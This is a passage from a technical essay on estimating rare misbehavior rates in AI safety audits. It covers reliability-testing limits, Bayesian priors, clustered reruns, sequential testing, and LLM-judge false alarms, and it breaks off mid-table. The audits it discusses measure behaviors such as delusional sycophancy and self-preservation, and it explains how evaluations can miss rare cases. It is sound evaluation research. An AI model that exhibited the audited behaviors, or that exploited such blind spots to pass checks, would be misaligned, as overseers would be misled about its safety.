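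Butler and Finelli also ruled out estimating a low failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, because such programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. If three programs vote on each answer and each fails once in 100,000 hours, multiplying the rates suggests that two will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that joint failures could instead occur once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably show none. An AI developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the miss rate of a safety filter is also assuming, without support, that the two fail independently.

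The one exception was a system that receives an input once a month and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, which needs only 16 days of testing to reach the same standard. Chatbots are closer to this case than aircraft are, because a developer can run thousands of conversations in parallel, which makes samples of 700,000 replies possible. Long agent tasks are slower and more expensive to test.

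*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no useful knowledge and watches a program run for some period without failing should give it a 50% chance of surviving another period of the same length. To give a program a 50% chance of running safely for a billion hours, the observer must therefore have already seen it do so for about a billion. Nearly the same result holds for rollouts. An observer who starts by treating every misbehavior rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees 300 clean rollouts, should give about a 50% chance that the next 300 will all be clean.

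Kalra and Paddock did the calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are more common, so a few million miles without any could be enough to bound their rates. But Kalra and Paddock expect real cars to have some, which raises the mileage, and they conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths or injuries.

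Readers have sometimes taken these papers to set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they meant this. They say the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. They add that faster computers had made huge simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to the simulation and to the program that decides whether each result is correct. In a Bloom audit, the auditor corresponds to the simulation and the judge to that program.

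### The Bayesian reply

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) answered the RAND report by pointing out that engineers already have evidence about a car before it goes on the road, from simulations, verified safety subsystems and experience with similar designs. A Bayesian analysis can count this evidence. In the RAND report, "95% confidence" means that cars worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record, whereas in a Bayesian analysis it means that the cars meet the target with 95% probability, given the evidence and the prior.

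When there are few or no failures, a Bayesian estimate depends largely on the prior. After 300 clean rollouts, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper bound of 0.99%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.64%, although both are supposed to represent ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example, in which an observer wants to conclude from 1,000 hours without failure that a program has an even chance of running a million hours. In the cases they work through, the observer must believe before the test that the chance is almost that high.

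Zhao and colleagues do not ask for a complete prior. They ask the assessor for one defensible statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most ε," and calculate with the least favorable prior that agrees with it. If testing produces no failures, the confidence that the rate is below a bound b is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ],

where θ is the starting confidence. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that an audit rate is below 1%, and the prior statement concerns a rate of at most 0.01%. A developer who starts 90% confident needs 76 clean rollouts. One who starts 50% confident needs 296, almost the same as the rule of three, and one who starts 10% confident needs 517. For driverless cars, a starting confidence of 90% that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target reduces the 275 million miles to about 69 million. That is also the figure in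 an earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

The advantage reverses when failures occur. In that earlier version, if the cars have 43 fatal accidents during testing, the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times more miles than the alternatives, because the accidents contradict the optimistic prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that an assessor who gives some probability to software being entirely free of faults can approach certainty as clean runs accumulate, but a single failure rules out that possibility no matter how many successes follow. For the developer with three flags in 300, the general version of the formula cuts a starting confidence of 90% to below 0.1%.

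So the reply works when the prior is well supported. A prior for a new language model has less support than one for a car's braking system, because the developer can't verify the model's parts separately. The previous model's rate is the obvious starting point, but it is a weak guide to behaviors that first appear with the new model.

### How far one clean result can move belief

Kaur avoids choosing a prior by measuring only how much a result should change one. Take two hypotheses about a model: its rate is p, or it is some fraction r of p. Dividing the probability of a clean test under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second gives the likelihood ratio,

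[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

A clean result multiplies the odds someone gave the higher rate before the test by this ratio. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a 44% chance instead of 50%. The developer's 300 rollouts would be better at distinguishing rates of 1% and 0.5%. The ratio there is 0.22, so a clean result would lower the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 18%.

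Solving for n gives the number of clean trials that multiply the odds by τ or less:

n ≈ −ln τ ÷ [p(1 − r)].

Halving the odds of a 1% misbehavior rate against a 0.5% rate takes 138 prompts with no misbehavior, and halving the odds of 0.01% against 0.005% takes 13,862. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the likelihood-ratio threshold τ must be 0.01. Reaching it takes 915 clean prompts for 1% against 0.5%, and 92,097 for 0.01% against 0.005%.

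The formula also gives the lowest rate about which a test of a given size can be informative. Kaur assumes that a tester can run at most 100,000 trials and compares each rate with half that rate. Below about 1.4 per 100,000, no clean test of that size can halve the odds. This boundary depends on the assumed limit, and Williams and colleagues sampled about seven times as many replies. With a million trials, it drops to 1.4 per million. It also depends on the choice of r. When the alternative is a model that never misbehaves (r = 0), the ratio becomes (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 0.05 gives the rule of three again. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the contribution is a figure that developers can calculate before they run a test.

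Kaur also compares the evidence from a clean result with that from a single failure. For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the two carry equal weight when p is 0.13%. At higher rates the clean result carries more, and at 1% it carries 1.4 times as much. But at 1% both results point toward safety. A model with that rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure favors the 0.5% hypothesis. At 0.1% or below, a single failure counts against the model and carries more weight than a clean result.

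Improving a test can provide more evidence than enlarging it. Kaur's formula depends on how differently dangerous and acceptable models respond to the test, and a skilled attacker can widen that difference. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this if dangerous models misbehave at a rate of 0.1% and acceptable ones at 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are illustrations, and a real tester would have to measure them, starting with a model known to have the problem. Gupta and colleagues' instructed models come close to such a control. One of them defended the dignity of objects in about 70% of rollouts, so four clean rollouts would cut the odds of a tendency that strong by a factor of more than 100, but would cut the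 odds of a 1% tendency by only 4%.

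## Repeated and similar scenarios

The intervals so far are calculated as if the developer's 300 rollouts were independent, but they are not if the audit ran 60 scenarios five times each. A scenario that produced delusional sycophancy once is likely to do so again, so a rerun gives the developer less information than a new scenario would. An estimate from 300 related rollouts can be as imprecise as one from 100 independent rollouts.

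### What a rerun adds

Suppose the auditor draws S scenarios independently from the audit distribution, and the developer runs each one m times. Let μ be the audit rate. If a flagged rollout counts as 1 and any other as 0, a single rollout has variance μ(1 − μ). Part of this comes from differences in p(s) between scenarios, and the rest from chance within a scenario. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share that comes from differences between scenarios:

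ρ = Var(p(s)) ÷ [μ(1 − μ)].

Model A always fails in 1% of scenarios and never fails in the rest, so its ρ is 1. Model B fails 1% of the time in every scenario, so its ρ is 0.

Averaging m runs of one scenario divides only the within-scenario part by m, so the average for that scenario has variance

ρμ(1 − μ) + (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ)/m = μ(1 − μ)/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Averaging over S independent scenarios divides this by S:

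variance of the elicitation rate = μ(1 − μ)/(Sm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that Sm independent rollouts would have. The bracketed factor is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the number of rollouts varies by scenario, the average is a reasonable substitute for m.

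The effective sample size never exceeds S ÷ ρ, however large m becomes. With 60 scenarios and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 120. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when language models rated the same item ten times, the ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

If one run of a scenario is flagged, the chance that the next run of the same scenario is flagged too is μ + ρ(1 − μ), which is close to ρ when the behavior is rare (μ is small). So if ρ = 0.5, a rerun of a flagged scenario is flagged again about half the time.

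### Sixty scenarios run five times

With 60 scenarios, five runs each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the effective sample size is 100. The developer's 1.0% rate therefore carries about as much information as one flag in 100 independent rollouts. The Clopper–Pearson interval is then roughly 0.03% to 5.4%, compared with 0.2% to 2.9% for three flags in 300 independent rollouts.

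Kaur warns against this shortcut because an effective sample size is usually a fraction, and the exact interval is defined only for a whole number of trials. The alternative is a beta-binomial model, in which p(s) follows a beta distribution across scenarios. With ρ fixed at 0.5, that model gives an interval of about 0.05% to 4.8%, so the shortcut's interval is slightly too wide here.

Other tests repeat their tasks in the same way. In *ClawsBench*, a test of AI agents on simulated email, calendar and document services, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) ran 44 tasks five times for each configuration. If ρ were also 0.5 there, those 220 runs would be equivalent to about 73 independent runs. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a ρ of 0.258 with 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent answers.

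The developer can't estimate ρ well from three flags. The standard estimate is 0.50 if all three came from one scenario and about zero if they came from three different scenarios, which would make the effective sample size 100 or 300, respectively. The developer could get a better estimate by rerunning each flagged scenario, say, 20 more times and seeing how often the behavior returns. It should leave these extra runs out of the elicitation rate, because they come only from scenarios that had already failed.

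Published results often lack the information needed to do any of this. For example, Kaur discusses a test from the Claude 2 model card in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. For four of the prompts, at least one response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. How often users would receive harmful responses depends on the share of responses that are harmful, but the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples.

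### Variants of one idea

Bloom can produce clusters even when it runs every scenario only once. Its diversity setting controls the share of scenarios that start from a distinct idea. With diversity at 0.2 and 50 rollouts, the auditor writes ten ideas and four variations of each. A 300-rollout audit at the same setting would have 60 ideas with five versions each. This matches the structure of the running example, except that no two scenarios would be identical.

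Besides rerunning each of 50 scenarios five times, Gupta and colleagues ran five variants of each of ten base scenarios. For each group of five, they plotted the standard deviation of the judge's scores against the average score. In both plots, scores varied little when the average was near the top or bottom of the scale, and most when it was in the middle.

The spread is low at the ends of the arch partly because five scores can average close to 1 only if nearly all of them are 1. The middle is more informative, because five scores of 5 would give a middling average with no spread. Gupta and colleagues found that scenarios in the middle could instead score high or low depending on small differences in the interaction. The variants had the same pattern as the exact reruns, which suggests that changing a scenario's details may add little more than running it again. However, the plots don't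 provide a value of ρ, and ten base scenarios would be too few to estimate one for a rare behavior.

An audit becomes less precise when a single choice of idea determines several scenarios, as happens with the diversity setting. Similarity between scenarios does not by itself reduce precision. If the auditor writes every scenario from scratch and a tenth of them involve telepathic pets, such scenarios have a probability of 0.1 under the audit distribution, and the formula for independent rollouts still holds.

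The calculation changes if the developer wants a rate for conversations with deluded users in general, not just those this auditor tends to write. The pet scenarios then count as one cluster, because thirty of them give little information about how the model treats a user who believes he is being followed. Kaur makes the same point about benchmarks built from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts per family, a ρ of only 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4, so 300 prompts give about as much information as 88 independent ones.

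### Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought the standard correction from the social sciences to language model tests. The correction doesn't require an estimate of ρ. For each cluster, the tester adds up how far each result is above or below the overall average, counting those below as negative, and squares the total. The tester then sums these squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of results to get the standard error. When results in a cluster differ from the average in the same direction, their differences add up before the squaring, which makes the standard error larger.

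In the running example, the clustered standard error is 0.99 percentage points if all three flags came from one scenario and 0.56 if they came from three. The ordinary formula gives 0.57 in both cases. Miller compared the two methods on real data from three tests, and squaring the ratio of the standard errors gives the design effect:

| Test | Results | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Approximate effective sample size |
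|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 |
| MGSM (math problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |

The number of questions is a poor guide to precision when the questions fall into large clusters. DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides only about a third as much information. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, includes clustered standard errors in a form suited to model tests.

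Miller's method still adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, so it has the same trouble with low rates as the textbook interval. If all three flags came from one scenario, the result is −0.9% to 2.9%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals of this type usually understate the uncertainty badly on small tests. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell-curve approximation.)

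The cluster bootstrap resamples the data instead of assuming a bell curve. The tester draws 60 scenarios at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and keeps all five runs of each one drawn. Repeating this thousands of times and recalculating the rate each time gives a range of plausible rates. The tester has to resample whole scenarios, because resampling single runs would treat runs of the same scenario as independent.

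The bootstrap works poorly for rare behaviors because few scenarios produce flags. If one scenario produced all three flags, 36% of the resamples would omit it and have a rate of zero. The middle 95% of the resampled rates would run from 0% to 3.0%, well below the beta-binomial model's upper limit of 4.8%. With no flags, every resample would give zero, and the interval would have zero width. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had a related problem with 20 test items and 84 answers to each. For one effect on harmful answers, the p-value was 0.025 from the standard test but 0.18 from the bootstrap, because a few resamples contained almost no variation in harmful answers. The paper relies on the 0.025, so its conclusion depends on the choice of method. A developer with only a few flags would do better to use the beta-binomial model and report the result for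 several values of ρ.

### Error bars from three suites

The error bars in Bloom's published benchmark show the standard deviation across three suites. They account for clustering without an estimate of ρ because each suite has its own scenarios. If the rollouts within a suite are closely related, rates vary more between suites and the error bars grow.

But readers can easily mistake the error bars for 95% intervals. A 95% interval for the average of three suites extends about 2.5 times as far as the error bar, because three numbers give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. For the earlier suites at 40%, 43% and 46%, the interval would extend about 7.5 points each way, while the error bar extends 3.

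At low rates, the size of the error bar depends mostly on chance. If the developer's three flags fell at random among three suites of 100, they would split 1–1–1 in about 22% of cases, 2–1–0 in 67%, and 3–0–0 in 11%. The error bar would be 0, 1.0 or 1.7 percentage points respectively, even though the elicitation rate is 1.0% in every case.

The error bars also don't include uncertainty from anything the three suites share, including the seed, the auditor and the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) calls for testers to vary these choices deliberately and measure the effect. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge was the largest source of variance, at 43.8%, and more rollouts with the same judge would not have reduced it.

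### New scenarios or more runs

For a fixed number of rollouts, new scenarios are always at least as good as repeats for estimating the audit rate, and the size of the advantage depends on ρ.

| How the developer spends 300 rollouts | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, 1 run each | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 scenarios, 3 runs each | 288 | 250 | 150 |
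| 60 scenarios, 5 runs each | 278 | 214 | 100 |
| 10 scenarios, 30 runs each | 190 | 77 | 19 |

The 0.02 column roughly matches the earlier invented example, in which p(s) was either 4% or 0.25%. When failure rates are that low in every scenario, repeats reduce precision only slightly.

Repeats make more sense if scenarios are expensive. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per scenario is

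m = √[(cost of a new scenario ÷ cost of a rollout) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ].

If a hand-built environment costs as much as 100 rollouts and ρ is 0.5, the best number of runs per environment is ten. In Bloom, writing a scenario usually costs less than running a long conversation, so the formula gives less than one run and the developer should run each scenario once. Messing tested the choice between repeating questions and adding new ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that added questions first and varied the prompt's wording once the questions ran out.

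The advice is different when the estimate covers only a fixed set of scenarios. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, estimated the average over 4,400 planned runs, five on each of 880 coding tasks, from only 1,100 runs. They ran every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. If the paired runs rarely disagree, one run predicts the other four well, and the interval around the estimate can be narrower. It was narrower on average than the interval from random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. This works because the 880 tasks are the entire population. A developer who reruns 60 Bloom scenarios learns more about those 60 but nothing about the scenarios the auditor might have written instead.

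Repeats are also necessary for telling two models apart or checking a fix. Testing both models on the same scenarios makes the comparison more precise if the same scenarios are difficult for both models, because differences in difficulty cancel when the tester subtracts one model's result from the other's on each scenario. In one of Miller's examples, where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the difference by a third. To get this benefit from Bloom, a developer has to reuse the old scenarios.

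### Stopping early and choosing the next test

Testers often decide when to stop by watching results as they arrive. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes running each prompt until its estimated failure rate settles, and reports diminishing returns after about 20 to 50 runs. This rule stops too soon for rare behavior. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of producing no failures in 50 runs, in which case its estimate will look settled at zero.

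A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every size at once. The tester can therefore look after every rollout and stop at any point. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction that spreads the allowed 5% error over all sample sizes. After n rollouts, the interval is the observed rate plus or minus

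√[ln(2 ÷ δₙ) ÷ 2n], where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 ÷ (π²n²).

At 300 rollouts this is ±16 percentage points, which is useless for a rate of 1%. The formula allows for the variance of a rate near 50%, and reaching ±1 point would take about 139,000 rollouts.

Methods that use the actual probabilities do much better. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, keep each candidate rate until the accumulated evidence against it passes a fixed threshold, which is 20 for 95% confidence. A basic version for independent rollouts calculates this evidence by dividing the average probability of the results over all rates from 0 to 100% by their probability at the candidate rate. For three flags in 300 rollouts, it gives an interval of 0.03% to 4.9%. The interval for a fixed sample size was 0.2% to 2.9%, so allowing the developer to stop at any time raises the upper end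 by about two percentage points.

Choosing each test based on earlier results is harder to correct for. Hsu and Shekhar's intervals allow it, but they require a fixed list of questions and a known probability of choosing each one, which is used to reweight the answers. Even then, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than their adaptive rules. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) used 43–44% fewer generations on agent tasks by choosing prompts adaptively, but gained little on JailbreakBench, where models responded to nearly all prompts in the same way. An audit with three flags in 300 is probably closer to JailbreakBench, so adaptive selection may gain little there too.

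A Bloom developer has neither a fixed list nor known probabilities. Suppose the developer reads the first 100 transcripts, rewrites the seed around the scenarios that worked best, and runs 200 more. The pooled rate mixes two audit distributions in proportions the developer chose partly by looking at the results. The developer should count only rollouts from the final seed. Kaur applies similar reasoning to human testers, counting a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial if the expert adapts each prompt to the last reply.

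Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, accept that a freely adapting audit can't measure average performance, and ask what it can establish. They test two hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is that it meets a minimum standard in every sufficiently large group of inputs.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that its search strategy will settle on a group below the standard within a set number of tests.

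The evidence against the hypothesis that the model meets the standard in every group works like a bet. Suppose the standard is 99% good behavior, and the auditor bets that the model achieves only 90% in some group. The stake starts at 1. Each flagged rollout multiplies it by 0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10, and each clean one by 0.90 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.91. If the hypothesis is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however the auditor chooses the tests and whenever it stops. The auditor can therefore reject the hypothesis once the stake reaches 20, and two flags within 18 rollouts are enough for that.

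Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, with rates from 58% to 100% across categories. With the standard set at 83%, their adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In simulations with science questions, an auditor given the location of the weakness in advance needed only 15 to 25 observations.

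Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no procedure of this kind can usefully reject the auditor's hypothesis before the set number of tests is complete. Even then, a pass means only that this auditor did not find a problem. In the simulations, audits with sampling plans fixed in advance often passed models that had a real weakness.

The test can also miss rare behavior because of how it defines a group. In the experiments, a group had to contain at least 5% of inputs. A model that fails on only 0.1% of inputs would score at least 98% in every such group, so it would pass any standard of 98% or lower.

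## Errors by the judge when the behavior is rare

An interval for 3 flags in 300 rollouts is reliable only if the judge's verdicts are. A judge can miss real cases or raise false alarms, but when the behavior is rare, false alarms distort the estimated rate far more than misses do. If two or three of the developer's 300 rollouts actually contain delusional sycophancy, the judge can miss at most three real cases but could wrongly flag nearly 300 others.

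### How false alarms fill up a low rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless rollouts it passes. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. If a fraction p of rollouts really show the behavior, then on average

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts real cases and the second counts false alarms. Suppose a judge catches 80% of real cases and passes 99% of harmless rollouts. In 100,000 rollouts it would produce these flags:

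| True rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Observed rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 900 | 8.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 1.8% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 1.1% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

With this judge, false alarms outnumber real catches whenever the true rate is below about 1.2%. At very low true rates, the observed rate also barely changes when the true rate does. A developer whose new training cut the behavior from 0.1% to 0.01% would see the observed rate fall only from 1.1% to 1.0%, and would probably conclude that the training had failed.

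Misses lower the observed rate and false alarms raise it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two errors cancel when the true rate is (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity). Below that, the observed rate is too high on average. For the judge in the table, the errors cancel at 4.8%, so on average it overestimates nearly every rate that a safety report would describe as low.

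### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation for p:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the developer's 1.0%, with sensitivity at 80%, it gives:

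| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25% |
| 99.8% | 1.00% |
| 99.5% | 0.63% |
| 99% | 0 |
| 98% | −1.3% |

If the judge's specificity is 99.5%, the three flags would on average include 1.5 real cases and 1.5 false alarms. At 99%, false alarms alone would produce the 1.0% flag rate, so the estimated rate of misbehavior is zero. At 98%, we would expect about six flags even if the model never misbehaved, so the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible.

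*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of Nature-family papers, faced the same limit. Its classifier decided whether items from two different reviewers were similar. On pairs with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 others, so its specificity was 96.8% and its false-alarm rate was 3.2%. Wherever the classifier's observed rate fell below 3.2%, the study set the corrected rate to zero. That is reasonable, but such a zero means only that the classifier can't detect anything so rare. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since three false alarms in 94 pairs are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The study therefore resampled the sensitivity and specificity along with the data when it calculated intervals.

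### The correction's own uncertainty

Suppose the developer checks its judge against human readers on 50 transcripts that contain the behavior and 200 that don't. The judge catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags one of the 200, which gives the 80% and 99.5% used above. Lee and colleagues provide an interval that combines the uncertainty from the audit and from this check. Here it runs from 0 to 3.3%, so the developer can no longer rule out that all three flags were false alarms.

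Nearly half of that uncertainty comes from the 200 harmless transcripts, and almost none from the 50 real cases. With 50 cases, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 66% to 90%, but the corrected rate only moves between 0.56% and 0.76% across that range. The specificity could be anywhere from about 97% to nearly 100%, which moves the corrected rate from zero to 1.2%. Human readers checking a judge for a rare behavior should therefore spend most of their time on harmless transcripts. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the work would give the developer more than ten harmless transcripts for every real case.

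By the rule of three, a judge with no false alarms in 200 harmless transcripts could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1.5%. If the behavior occurs in 0.1% of rollouts and the judge catches 80% of it, a 1.5% false-alarm rate would produce about 19 false alarms for every real catch. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 harmless transcripts with no errors, ten times the size of its whole audit.

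*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds bounds on the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate into the estimate, instead of exact values. If the developer knows only that sensitivity is between 70% and 90% and that the false-alarm rate is at most 1.5%, an observed flag rate of 1.0% is consistent with any true rate from 0 to 1.4%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the judge's estimated error rates in hypothesis tests of whether a model's misbehavior rate is below a limit. With the developer's judge, a true rate of 1% corresponds to a flag rate of 1.3%, so a test for a 1% limit compares the flag rate with 1.3%.

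### One judge, two target models

Checking a judge takes a lot of work, but the result can be reused across models only if the judge makes the same errors on each of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, with two models answering and two others judging. Fiedler measures a judge by J, defined as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the denominator of the correction. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's. Using one shared set of error rates for the comparison led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

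Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and an interval for the difference. I don't expect that check to be enough for rare behaviors, because very small differences matter.

Suppose the developer's next model misbehaves as often as the current one, 0.63% of the time, but its warmer style leads the judge to flag 1% of harmless transcripts instead of 0.5%. The observed rate would rise from 1.0% to 1.5%, and correcting it with the old error rates would give 1.25%, twice the true rate. J would have changed by only 0.005. In Fiedler's tests, the intervals for the difference extended more than 0.1 in each direction, so those tests could not have detected a change that small.

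### What Bloom's validation measured

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's judge on 40 transcripts, chosen from across the range of scores and covering 12 behaviors. They scored the transcripts by hand, had about a dozen models score the same ones, and calculated each model's Spearman rank correlation with the hand scores. This correlation is 1 when two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. These two models had an advantage because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's prompts by studying their mistakes.

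A rank correlation compares only the order of scores, so it can be perfect even when the judge flags more transcripts than human readers do. Suppose the readers score five transcripts 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, and the judge scores them 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. With a cutoff of 7, the readers flag one transcript and the judge flags three. The judge passes only two of the four harmless transcripts, a specificity of 50%.

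Gupta and colleagues examined the cutoff more directly by grouping scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human readers agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. The few large disagreements came from jargon-heavy transcripts and borderline behavior, with no systematic pattern. This is reassuring for a behavior that appears in 40% of rollouts, but 40 transcripts are too few to check the judge for one that appears in 1%. Even if all 40 had been harmless and the judge had flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%.

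The benchmark's own results put a much tighter limit on the judge's false-alarm rate than the 40 transcripts do. A judge that flags almost nothing in a set of transcripts can't have a high false-alarm rate on them, because every false alarm is a flag. Opus 4.1 flagged at most one of Claude Opus 4.5's 300 rollouts for delusional sycophancy, so its false-alarm rate on those rollouts is at most about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. This limit applies to only one target model, and all three of the developer's flags could still be false.

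Gupta and colleagues also had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude models, particularly Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal, especially for self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning. Random variation tends to inflate a low rate because more transcripts score just below the cutoff than just above it, so random one-point changes move more of them over the cutoff than under it. Averaging several scores reduces this problem, but it doesn't correct a judge that repeats the same mistake, such as giving an 8 every time a user is plainly writing fiction. If the developer ran that scenario five times, one misunderstanding could account for all three flags.

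### Reading transcripts by hand

The developer should start by having someone read the three flagged cases, which is easy with so few. Suppose the reader confirms two and finds that the third came from a novelist asking for dialogue. The confirmed rate is then 2 in 300, or 0.67%, and false alarms no longer affect it.

Missed cases are harder to deal with. If the reader also checks a random 100 of the 297 unflagged transcripts and finds no cases, as many as seven could remain among the other 197, and the share of rollouts with the behavior could be as high as 3.0%. Reading all 297 would show how many the judge missed. At five minutes each, that takes about 25 hours, which is reasonable for a figure in a safety report.

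In larger audits, readers can check only a sample of the unflagged transcripts. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 rollouts, the judge flags 300, and readers confirm 150. The readers then check 1,000 of the 29,700 unflagged transcripts and find one real case. That case represents about 30, so the estimate is 180 in 30,000, or 0.60%. But because the readers found only one case, the number of missed cases could be anywhere from 1 to 165, which puts the rate between 0.50% and 1.05%. The developer can narrow this range by having readers check a larger share of the transcripts that scored 5 or 6 than of those that scored 1, as long as it weights each transcript by the number it represents.

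**Prediction-powered inference** combines the two sources differently. Readers label a random sample of rollouts, and the developer measures how far the judge's flag rate exceeds the readers' rate on that sample. It then subtracts this excess from the judge's rate on the rollouts that nobody read:

estimate = judge's rate on unread rollouts − (judge's rate − readers' rate on the sample).

The method doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also analyze a refinement, PPI++, which multiplies the judge's contribution by a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

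More precise than Rogan–Gladen can still mean worse than ignoring the judge. Suppose the developer runs 500 rollouts and can afford to have 200 read. The true rate is 0.63%, and the judge has the same 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. Chen and colleagues' formulas give the standard errors for the first four methods below, and a standard sampling calculation gives the fifth:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
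|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, 200 random readings | 1.00 |
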